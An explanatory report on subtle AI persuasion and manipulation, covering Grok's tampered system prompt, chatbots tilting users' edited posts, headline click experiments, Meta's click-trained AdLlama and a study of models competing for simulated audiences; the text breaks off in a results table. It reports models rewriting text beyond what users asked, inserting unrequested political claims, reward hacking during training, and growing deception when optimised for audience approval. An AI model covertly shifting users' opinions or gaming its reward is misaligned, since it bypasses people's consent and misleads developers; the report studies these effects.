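# Subtle persuasion and manipulation by AI systems at population scale

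## What is subtle influence, and how does it differ from open persuasion?

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, help people write, edit, summarise and decide. They can also change what people think. In *overt persuasion*, the system openly argues for a position. *Subtle influence* is a change in someone's opinion or choice caused by how an AI system words, selects or arranges material, when the person did not ask to be persuaded and nobody declared an attempt to persuade them.

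A typical case of subtle influence is an AI tool that shifts the opinion in a post while polishing it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. A user who leans towards AI in schools drafts the sentence "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students" and clicks a button marked "Improve my post". The tool returns a livelier version that urges everyone to embrace AI and promises a revolution in education. The user likes it better and publishes it. LinkedIn, the professional networking site, offered such a button for more than two years before withdrawing it. The researchers also told models to improve real posts while keeping the author's meaning. In one, a wry remark that wanting a better world "makes me ugly" became a declaration of being "unapologetically beautiful". Their classifiers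 scored the original at 0.704 and the edit at 0.965 on a scale from 0 (against feminism) to 1 (in favour).

A system has a *tilt* if its output consistently leans towards one side of a question, whether or not anyone intended it, so a single lively edit is little evidence of tilt. Tilt differs from influence, which is an effect on people, so a tilted draft that nobody reads influences nobody. The edit to the post could influence the author, who now has stronger words under their own name, and the readers, who take those words for the author's own.

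Subtle influence gives neither the author nor the readers much reason to be on guard. By contrast, people generally know when someone is trying to persuade them, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. People who don't know they are being influenced cannot consent to it and may fail to resist it. But hidden influence is not necessarily strong. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that one open conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert argument.

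### Persuasion, manipulation and nudges

Researchers define *persuasion* differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it for both rational persuasion and manipulation. The two accounts differ mostly in their labels, since both distinguish giving reasons from worse forms of influence. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning.

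The contrast is clear in theory but hard to apply. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. The coach is both offering evidence and exploiting a weakness, and it is not obvious which one gets the client to the gym.

In an influential proposal, the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. This definition fits misdirection and slanted framing well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists cases that it misses. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. Influence that works without reasons is not always manipulative, either. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer almost no evidence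 about their everyday habits, and few people would object.

A *nudge* is a small change in how options are presented that shifts people's choices predictably without forbidding any option. The term comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who had in mind deliberate changes that help people choose better. The standard disputed example is whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by saying that 90% of patients survive an operation rather than that 10% die. Some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more readily when they hear the first wording. Defenders of nudges reply that the surgeon has to use some wording, and any wording will influence the patient. The encyclopedia answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The defence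 therefore works better for a surgeon who gave the wording no thought than for one who chose it for its effect. A model that summarises a debate is in a similar position to the surgeon, since it has to put one side first.

The boundary of subtle influence is also disputed and depends on what the user asked for. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready. A Claude Haiku model, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. These changes clearly exceed the request. If the student had asked for a stronger essay, they might have wanted a firmer conclusion, but hardly the opposite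 premise. A request to "improve my post" falls somewhere between the two.

### Does manipulation require intent?

Susser and his co-authors include intention in their definition of manipulation. The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a weaker requirement, under which a manipulator may simply want the other person to do something and be reckless about the means.

Software makes it harder to decide whether manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts, and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. It could well settle on tricks that anyone would call manipulation if a human designer had picked them. One response is that manipulation doesn't require intent. Another is that it does, so the algorithm does not manipulate anyone, however bad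 the result. Some philosophers take a middle position and say that technology manipulates in a looser sense. On Michael Klenk's account, influence is manipulative when it is exerted without concern for whether it shows people real reasons, so a machine that has no such concern can manipulate. Another option is to blame designers who took too little care.

Carroll and colleagues treat intent as one of four aspects of AI manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm. Under their working test, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This test separates systematic patterns from flukes, but researchers have no agreed way to check whether a system meets it, because they cannot see a model's plans.

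Much of the disagreement is about what the concept is for. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but it matters much less to the person whose vote or purchase changed. A 2023 text from European legislators, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, does not require intent. It would ban certain manipulative techniques that have the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, provided that significant harm follows or is likely. The definition of subtle influence also depends on effect rather than intent, and it does not settle whether a particular case is manipulation as well.

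### Three origins of a tilt

The company or person that runs a chatbot for others, called the operator, usually steers it with a *system prompt*. This is a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and that users normally do not see. An operator can change it in minutes, and the change affects every user at once.

The best-known example was not at all subtle. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to raise a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) recounts that a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics and got an answer about the supposed genocide. The South African government says that there is no evidence of persecution and that claims of genocide are unfounded, according to Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates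 Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*. SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators had instructed it to address it. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but xAI confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized" change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's review process, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial...* (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee. The company promised to publish its system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

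Users caught the change the same day because the topic appeared where nobody had raised it. A change is harder to spot when it affects answers to questions people do ask. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), for example, reports that Grok had named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk objected and promised a fix by morning, after which Grok's answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. Someone who saw only the second answer would not have noticed anything odd.

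An instruction can tilt a model's answers on a topic without mentioning that topic. On X, Grok writes three short points of context for a feature called "Explain this post". Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the feature's published prompt on 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. They found that 35% of Grok's points supported the author's side when the post was pro-choice, compared with a majority when it was pro-life. They then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. The imbalance depended on a single guideline, which called for "truthful and based insights" and for challenging mainstream narratives if necessary. Without it, they could no longer distinguish the imbalance from zero. The sample is small and covers one topic, and another model did the classifying. Still, the removal test links the tilt to a specific guideline, which Grok's output alone could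 not show.

**Training that rewards a response from people.** After a model has learned from general text, developers shape its behaviour further in a stage called *post-training*, often by rewarding outputs that people approve of. Other systems, such as video recommenders, learn from clicks or watch time. Either kind of system can sometimes earn reward by changing the person. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that steers viewers into a very long video series, because people who have already spent hours on something tend to continue. A system could learn to do this without any designer intending it. It won't necessarily do so, since the training may be too short or the data too limited, and a system with little power over people would earn little extra reward this way.

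Language models learn by imitating what people have written, including one-sided and manipulative writing, and can absorb a lean from it. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from five families lean in largely similar directions when they edit posts, and suggest overlapping internet data as a possible reason. If they are right, switching to a competitor's model would often leave the lean in place. Some of the lean may also come from models misreading posts. One post in their collection mocked alarm about melting ice with the tag #climatechangehoax, and a model rewrote it as an earnest appeal tagged #ClimateAction.

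A single system can combine all of these. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises tests by The New York Times, which found that by July 2025 xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions in an ideology survey. Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, so even a model's owner has imperfect control over its political leaning.

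### What "population scale" means

Abdulhai and colleagues note that more than a billion people use language models every week, most commonly for help with writing. The resulting text also reaches many people who never use a chatbot. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) gathers estimates of how much public writing bears signs of AI assistance. The share is 24% for corporate press releases and about 38% for posts on question-answering and blogging platforms, but under 3% on Reddit. At the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, models wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews. These figures don't measure how much of the assisted text is slanted or whether it changed anyone's mind. But at this scale even very small effects are of interest, because 1% of a billion people is ten million.

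### How researchers measure a small shift

People change their minds for many reasons, and heavy AI users differ from other people. A *randomised experiment* deals with both problems. Researchers decide by chance who gets, say, a tilted summary and who gets a neutral one. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so if their later opinions differ by more than chance would produce, the summary caused the difference.

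If support for a policy rises from 50% to 51%, it has risen by one *percentage point*. For answers on a scale, researchers often use the *standard deviation* (SD), the usual spread of answers across people, so that they can compare studies with different scales. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one SD works out at roughly 1.4 points on a five-point scale, so their covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 SD moved answers by about 0.05 points. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is split about evenly, a shift of 0.1 SD roughly corresponds to four people in every hundred moving from one side of the issue to the other.

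In many experiments, the treatment never reaches some of the people assigned to it. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, counting those people too. For example, if 60 of every 100 people assigned to a tilted assistant see tilted text and move five points on a 100-point scale, and the other 40 do not move, the intention-to-treat effect is three points. That is the right number for estimating what would happen if a company switched on the tilt for all its users, but it understates the effect on people who read the tilted text.

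A result is by convention *statistically significant* if a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty when the treatment does nothing. Significance depends on the size of both the experiment and the effect. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion split near the middle, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 percentage points, and a true shift of one point would usually go undetected. With 100,000 in each group, the margin is about 0.4 points, and the same shift would be easy to detect. An insignificant result therefore doesn't prove that there is no effect, and a significant effect may be too small to matter. Whether it matters depends on what is at stake. One point makes little difference to a policy with 70% support, but it would pass a referendum that would otherwise have failed with 49.6%.

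## How can a model learn from media and audience records what moves people?

A system that sways readers reliably, rather than by luck, must have learned something about *levers*, the features of a message, such as a fact, an emotion or a framing, that change how an audience responds. It can learn about them from two sources. The first is text alone. Advertisements, sermons and campaign speeches show how people write when they want to move others, and a language model that learns to predict such text also learns to produce it. But the text rarely shows whether it worked. The second source is text paired with a record of what the audience did next, such as clicking, liking, buying or leaving.

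Media and audience records overlap because writers copy what succeeds. The Max Planck Society's *Journalism* describes a study of headlines from four international news outlets and some 30 million more from a wider collection. The study found that news headlines came to resemble clickbait over the years. Pietro Nickl explains there that certain features of language spread because they do well in the competition for attention online, sometimes without writers or readers noticing. A model trained only on recent headlines therefore learns a little about what people clicked. But its training data includes few headlines that failed, because publishers discard them.

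### What models learn about emotion from text

A model could plausibly learn from text alone how to use emotion to move people, since stories and conversations are full of it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, in which a character feels that emotion, and recorded the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged these numbers over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a *vector* for each emotion, a pattern of internal activity that goes with it.

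The vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. The "terrified" vector stayed low when a user cheerfully wrote that they felt great after taking 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a safe dose, but rose when the researchers changed only the dose, to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The model also has separate patterns for the speaker's emotion and the other party's. The vectors are arranged much as people arrange emotions, with a main axis from unpleasant to pleasant that correlates at 0.81 with human ratings.

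Turning a vector up or down changes what the model writes. In one test, a user says their paintings predict the future and they are now scared to paint disasters. Normally the model disagrees politely and suggests sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With the "loving" vector turned up, it tells the user that artists often see what is coming and calls the ability a gift. This is the closest the work comes to influence, since a frightened person might well believe the second reply. But the researchers scored the replies for flattery and harshness and did not measure what a reader came to believe.

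The vectors probably come from ordinary text, since they work the same way for fictional characters as for the assistant and are largely similar before and after post-training. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that human writing already contains a rich structure of emotion concepts, which a model can inherit without having emotions of its own. Whether the model feels anything makes little difference to its influence, just as a copywriter need not be sad to write a sad advertisement. The model can recognise emotional text and produce it on demand, but audience records are needed to determine whether sadness will make an audience read on.

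### Early attempts to learn from audiences

In 2023, researchers at Adobe trained a language model on content together with records of how people had responded to it, such as views and likes. A second Adobe project, *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024), introduced PersuasionBench, a set of automated tests of persuasive ability. Companies often post nearly the same marketing message twice in different words. The researchers collected 180 million tweets from company accounts and found about 1.57 million pairs of tweets from the same account, posted within 45 days of each other, that had similar meanings but different numbers of likes. A model could then practise choosing the more popular tweet or rewriting the less popular one.

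The pairs have two weaknesses as evidence about persuasion. Likes are a poor measure of persuasion, because someone who likes a phone maker's tweet may already own the phone. Users were also not randomly assigned to see one tweet or the other, so the more popular one may have benefited from a product launch or a famous follower rather than from its wording. A randomised experiment removes the second weakness, and one news site ran tens of thousands of them.

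### Upworthy's headline experiments

Upworthy, a US publisher founded in 2012, promoted stories about social issues under headlines that many people called clickbait. In one of its first successes, it took a video captioned only as Zach Wahls talking about family and renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The video drew 17 million views. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of every test the company ran between January 2013 and April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The 32,487 experiments cover about 538 million viewings and 8.2 million clicks.

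Before promoting an article, editors prepared several "packages", each with a headline and an image. The website's software randomly assigned each visitor a package and counted the clicks. When two packages share an image, any difference in click rates beyond chance comes from the wording. Some packages sat at the bottom of the page, where many visitors never scrolled, so the results are intention-to-treat effects, which include visitors who never saw the package they were assigned. The archive holds only totals for each package, with no data on individual readers.

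Not all the experiments were sound. *Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, a cache, which stores copies of pages to save time, probably served one package at a time instead of mixing them. This may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, and the researchers advise leaving them out.

### Which features win clicks

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, found that each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, and the average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word adds about three clicks per 10,000 views. The study came out before the correction, and its data include the faulty months.

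Before seeing the main data, the team predicted that words of sadness, fear and anger would raise clicks and that words of joy would lower them. They were right about sadness and joy, but fear lowered clicks and anger had no clear effect. They suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which other people can see, than for clicking, which is private. A model that has only read about emotions could easily make similar mistakes, since specialists who knew the literature were wrong about two of the four emotions.

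*News is better "24/7" than "twenty-four/seven"* reports that headlines with at least one numeral got 5.2% more clicks at Upworthy and 3.6% more at the Washington Post, after allowing for other features. Upworthy randomised whole headlines, so those with numerals usually differed in other wording too. The researchers therefore ran a separate experiment with 765 people, who chose headlines with "3" more often than those with "three" or "several". Since "3" and "three" carry the same information, the researchers think people take a numeral as a sign that the story is worth their time.

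Professional taste doesn't always predict what an audience will choose. According to *Reading dies in complexity*, simpler headlines won more clicks at both publishers, but journalists showed no preference for them.

Other features help or hurt depending on the alternatives. News sites often withhold a detail to make readers curious, such as "you won't believe what she found". In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) list nine earlier results on such headlines. In three, the headlines put readers off, in two they attracted readers, and four were inconclusive. They then scored headlines in 8,977 Upworthy experiments for how concrete the wording was. More concrete wording raised clicks when the headlines in a test were vague on the whole, but lowered clicks when they were already concrete. A fixed list of winning features would therefore mislead a writer part of the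 time, which is one reason to train a model on whole headlines instead.

### Asking a model and training it

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, compared a model's predictions when simply prompted with its predictions after training on clicks. They excluded the months of faulty Upworthy data and compared only headlines for the same article with the same image and opening paragraph. From each experiment, they took the pair of headlines whose click rates differed most clearly. They trained the model on pairs from experiments before October 2014 and tested on 2,892 pairs from later ones.

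They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model with eight billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They first gave it both headlines and asked which it would click on. It picked the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. They then *fine-tuned* it, which means they trained it further on a particular kind of data. The version that reached 86.5% was given the headlines from a test side by side, and training adjusted it until the probabilities it gave them matched their shares of the clicks. The training took 43 minutes on a single Apple M5 Max chip.

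| Method | Winners picked, out of 2,892 pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Simple word-frequency classifier, trained on clicks | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked and shown ten similar solved pairs | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on shares of clicks | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on counts of clicks | 87.4% |

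Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model, did much better than the small model when asked, but a fine-tuned model with less than a tenth of Qwen3-8B's parameters easily beat Opus. More elaborate prompting hardly helped. Opus reached 73.7% on a sample of 600 pairs with extended reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts. The older Twitter tests showed a similar gap. Jung and An report that GPT-4o chose the more popular tweet in 60–62% of cases, while a smaller model trained on likes did so in 76–81%. The prompted models seem to lack data on how audiences responded, rather than size or reasoning ability.

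Models may already have seen the archive, since it is public. To check, Jung and An gave Qwen3-8B the first half of each of 600 headlines and let it continue. It completed one exactly, and it recalled winning headlines no better than losing ones. The model therefore probably had not memorised the headlines, though it could still have partly memorised the click counts.

The 86.5% figure also comes from pairs with a clear winner. When the same model had to pick the best headline in each test, from about four on average, it succeeded 46.1% of the time, against 25.1% for guessing. That would still be useful to an editor, but the model is far from fully predicting which headlines readers prefer.

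### Why the calculation needs a term for the article

The version that learned from counts makes the logic easier to see. It treats each viewing as the toss of a heavily weighted coin that comes up "click" about once in a hundred times. The model reads one headline, followed by a question about whether the reader would click, and gives a score to each of the possible answers "click" and "skip". The difference between the two is the headline's score, *s*. The predicted click rate for headline *j* of article *i* is

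r_ij = σ(α_i + s_ij), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and α_i stands for the appeal of the article itself. If n_ij people saw the headline and c_ij of them clicked, training looks for the scores that make the observed clicks as probable as possible. It does so by maximising the *binomial log-likelihood*:

L = Σ_i Σ_j [ c_ij log r_ij + (n_ij − c_ij) log(1 − r_ij) ].

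The first part rewards the model for predicting a high rate where people clicked, and the second for predicting a low rate where they did not.

A story about a rescued dog might draw 3% of viewers under a dull headline, while one about tax law draws 1% under a brilliant headline. Without α_i, the model could fit these numbers only by giving the dull headline the higher score. That score would reflect how much people like dogs, which doesn't help an editor choose a headline for a story about tax law. With α_i, the article's own term captures the dog story's popularity, and a headline scores higher only if it does better than other headlines on the same article.

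There is also a statistical reason. Upworthy randomly assigned headlines to visitors within a test, but the mix of visitors on the site that day was not random. Its staff told Matias and colleagues that a widely shared story about a celebrity could briefly fill the site with that celebrity's fans. Comparisons between articles therefore mix the effect of the wording with differences between visitors, and α_i includes both the article's appeal and the visitors' habits.

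For example, in one of Jung and An's pairs, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a click rate of 1.20%, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had 0.27%. Applying the inverse of σ to these rates gives −4.41 and −5.91, so the two scores must differ by 1.50, whatever α_i is. If the article had been more appealing, with α_i one unit higher, the click rates would have been about 3.2% and 0.7%, and the scores would still differ by 1.50.

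For any set of scores, the best α_i is the value that makes the predicted clicks in a test add up to the actual total, and Jung and An recalculate it during training. With α_i set this way and click rates so low, the model's task is almost the same as predicting how a test's clicks divide among its headlines. In the superhero pair, the winner would get 82% of the clicks if equally many people saw each headline. Because the two tasks are so similar, training on counts (87.4%) and on shares (86.5%) gave results too close to tell apart. Jung and An also tried replacing the separate α_i with one value for all articles, but that training run did not converge, so how much accuracy the term adds is unknown.

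When asked, Qwen3-8B and Opus both picked the Batman headline, which lost, while the model fine-tuned on shares picked the winner. Jung and An chose the example by a rule that required this outcome and a question mark in only the losing headline, so it illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how common it is. It also doesn't show which words mattered, because the headlines differ in several ways. The winner uses the first person and withholds the superhero's name, and only the loser ends with a question.

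Across all the pairs, headlines with question marks tended to lose. The correlation between having one and winning was −0.17, on a scale from −1 to 1. When asked, Qwen3-8B favored headlines with question marks (+0.08), while Opus disfavored them, but less than half as strongly as readers did (−0.07). After training on clicks, Qwen3-8B came close to the readers' figure. Writers presumably use questions because they expect them to attract readers, and a model that learns from their text may learn both to write questions and to predict that they attract readers. Numerals, the first person and longer headlines each correlated with winning at about +0.11.

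The fine-tuned models learned more than such a list of features. Jung and An retrained one version after removing every headline with a question mark from its training data, and its accuracy on test pairs with question marks did not measurably drop.

### Where prediction fails

The advantage of training on behaviour does not hold everywhere. Jung and An repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model to ask and the following records:

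- **Likes on short videos.** Given the title and a description of four frames for 200 new videos, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B told popular from unpopular ones 78% of the time, against 58% for Sonnet.
- **Clicks on a personalised news page.** Both models saw up to ten headlines that the reader had clicked before and had to pick the next one from a list of up to five. Sonnet was right 38.6% of the time and the fine-tuned model 38.1%, where guessing would give about 22%.
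- **Watch time on short videos.** Each pair contained two videos that the same person saw on the same day, of which they watched only one for long. From the captions, every method scored between 52% and 56%, close to the 50% of guessing.

The first two records are weaker evidence than Upworthy's because a recommendation system had chosen what people saw. The news result still suggests that a reader's history can partly substitute for training. A chatbot that remembers a user's past choices might predict that user fairly well without being fine-tuned on clicks.

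Watch time is probably hard to predict partly because a caption contains little of what keeps someone watching. There must be another reason too, since Sonnet rose to 59.4% when it was also given the viewer's recent watch history. The fine-tuned model had the same information and gained almost nothing, so it evidently had not learned to use that history in training.

Even for headlines, the evidence comes from one English-language publisher and ends in 2015. Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and tested only the most promising, so the archive covers a narrow range of writing. Robertson and colleagues found that later stories drew fewer clicks, possibly because readers had tired of the style. A model trained on last year's clicks could become less accurate for the same reason.

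### From clicks to beliefs

For a model that predicts clicks this well to change what people think, it would also have to write text that attracts clicks, and that text would have to change readers' beliefs.

A writing system could plausibly produce fifty headlines and publish the one with the highest predicted click rate, and Jung and An acknowledge that their model could help to optimise clickbait. But their model has learned only from headlines that human editors thought worth testing. Among thousands of machine-written headlines, the top scorer may just be one whose click rate the model overestimates. Training on real responses to a system's own text would reduce this problem, and Meta has trained its ad-writing model, AdLlama, with rewards based on past clicks.

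The second step is much weaker because a click doesn't show what the reader thought of the headline. Someone who clicks on the superhero headline may agree with it, think it ridiculous or just want to know which superhero it means. Both headlines lead to the same article, so the test measures how many people wanted to read it, not what they concluded. Robertson and colleagues also warn that a preference for negative headlines doesn't show that readers felt worse. *Numeric social-media posts engage people with climate science* similarly leaves open whether people thought about the numbers or merely took them as a sign that the author could be trusted.

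Clicks also miss most of the audience. More than 98% of the viewings in Upworthy's archive ended without a click, and the data don't record how those headlines affected people's beliefs. The headlines could still have influenced people who didn't click. According to *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, only 40% of news readers go beyond the headline, and a misleading headline can affect their judgement even when the article does not support it.

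Writing a headline to win clicks can even make it less persuasive. Such headlines often work by leaving information out, while in open persuasion, packing in information is one of the most effective methods. "This one habit could add years to your life" may attract clicks because it holds back the answer, but someone who scrolls past learns nothing. With "Walking daily could add years to your life", everyone who reads the headline learns the claim but has less reason to click.

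Clicks can still affect opinion, because they determine which articles people read. If 100,000 people see each superhero headline, about 1,200 read the article under the first and 270 under the second. If the article changes the mind of one reader in fifty, the first headline leads to 24 changed minds and the second to about five. The true ratio could differ, because the extra readers may be harder or easier to convince. Still, a system that gave the headlines that draw more clicks only to articles on one side of a debate would shift what a population reads toward that side, without making any article more convincing.

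To learn directly what changes beliefs, a model would need data from experiments in which people are shown randomly assigned text and then asked what they think. Much of the mathematics could stay the same, with agreement replacing clicks and α_i representing the position's initial popularity, so that the model would not attribute that popularity to the wording. The main obstacle is collecting the data, because researchers would have to ask people for their opinions, whereas websites record clicks automatically.

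Having language models play survey respondents may be an inexpensive way around this. Jung and An cite a review by Graeber and Roth of more than 100 such simulation studies, which found that the models often get the direction of an effect right but are far less reliable about its size. They also cite work by Feroz and Kunst in which simulated readers overstated the effects of rewriting headlines. This is a serious weakness when the influence is subtle, because the real effect on opinion may be one percentage point or less.

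## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for clicks, sales or approval?

A developer can train a writing model using a second model that predicts which headline will win clicks. The predictor, called a *reward model* when used this way, scores each text the writing model produces, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. This strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not the developer intended it.

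### How Meta trained AdLlama

Businesses place ads on Facebook through Meta's Ads Manager, which has a feature called Text Generation. An advertiser types ad text, and a language model suggests other versions. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions at once. The model that Meta launched in November 2023 was a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained to imitate examples of well-rewritten ads without any information about which ads people clicked on. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a successor, AdLlama, on records of clicks.

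The records came from advertisers who had written several texts for the same ad by hand and let Meta's software test them. The image and the target audience stayed the same, so only the text differed. The team made about seven million pairs of these texts and marked the one with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner. Meta's software was also optimising the ads while it tested them, so these comparisons may isolate the effect of the text less well than Upworthy's, which used random assignment.

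The reward model reads a prompt, x, and a version of the ad text, y, and gives the version a score, r(x, y). It estimates the probability that version y₁ gets a higher click rate than version y₂ as

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the same function as in the headline calculation. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners as probable as possible. Both versions belong to the same ad, so the appeal of the product and the picture cancels out.

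The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs. Jung and An reached 86.5% with headlines, but they tested on pairs with a clear winner, and many of Meta's pairs were probably close to a tie. At a click rate of 3%, a text with 2,000 views, the minimum in Meta's data, gets about 60 clicks, give or take eight. If one version is truly 7% better than another, the worse one will still have the higher click rate about a third of the time. So some of the reward model's apparent mistakes are pairs where the data lists the wrong winner.

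Meta then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each and adjusts to earn more. Starting from an improved imitation model, the team had it write new versions of ads from a collection of about 5.5 million human-written texts, and the reward model scored them. Training looks for the writing model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x), π_ref(· | x)) − α · length(y) ].

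E is the average over the prompts x and the versions y that the model writes for them. The first term is the score. The second is a penalty for drifting from π_ref, the reference model. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average logarithm of how many times likelier each text has become under the new model. A text whose probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 contributes log 100, or about 4.6. β sets the weight of the drift penalty, and α sets the weight of a penalty on length, which was added because the ads otherwise grew too long. Together, these terms train the model to write short ads that the reward model predicts will win clicks and that stay close to what the original model would have written.

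The drift penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from ads that people wrote. Its scores are less reliable for unusual text, and a writing model can score higher by exploiting the errors, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The penalty did not fully prevent this. After enough training, the scores kept rising while the ads became irrelevant or repetitive, so the team used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to pick an earlier version of the writing model.

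### The ten-week trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 17,217 advertisers in the United States AdLlama and another 17,632 the imitation model. Together, they created about 640,000 ad variations. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (about 3.3% of views, compared with about 3.1%). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the data are compatible with gains from under 1% to about 13%.

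This is an intention-to-treat effect because it covers all of an advertiser's new ads that sought a response such as a click or a purchase, including those with no AI-written text. Only about a quarter of the advertisers had created an AI-written ad in the months before the trial, so the gain on ads that used AdLlama's text may have been larger.

Some of the gain may come from having more ad variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, against 16.8 in the other group, for about the same number of ads. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that do best, so AdLlama gave it more to choose from. The trial also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how AdLlama would do against a human copywriter.

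Someone who saw ten such ads a day would click on about 120 of them in a year instead of 113, and would hardly notice the difference. But an advertiser whose ads get a million views would receive about 2,000 extra clicks, and once the model exists, rewriting one more ad costs almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues cite a projection that businesses worldwide would spend $513 billion on online ads in 2025. If better wording made that spending 1% more effective, the gain would be worth about $5 billion a year.

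Advertisers usually want purchases, but the team trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. They measured clicks, views and the numbers of ads and variations, but not whether the rewritten ads were still accurate. The click-based reward does not include accuracy, and the penalty for drifting from the original model protects accuracy only to the extent that the original model was accurate.

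### Competing for simulated customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to find out what else a model learns when it competes for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay true to the source.

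Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the entire training audience by playing 20 characters with short biographies, among them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, commented on them and chose a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the messages that most characters preferred. In a second version, called *text feedback*, the writing model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

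El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o judged whether sales pitches were deceptive and whether speeches and posts contained figures that were not in the source. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Flagged messages before training | Flagged messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
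| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign speeches | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
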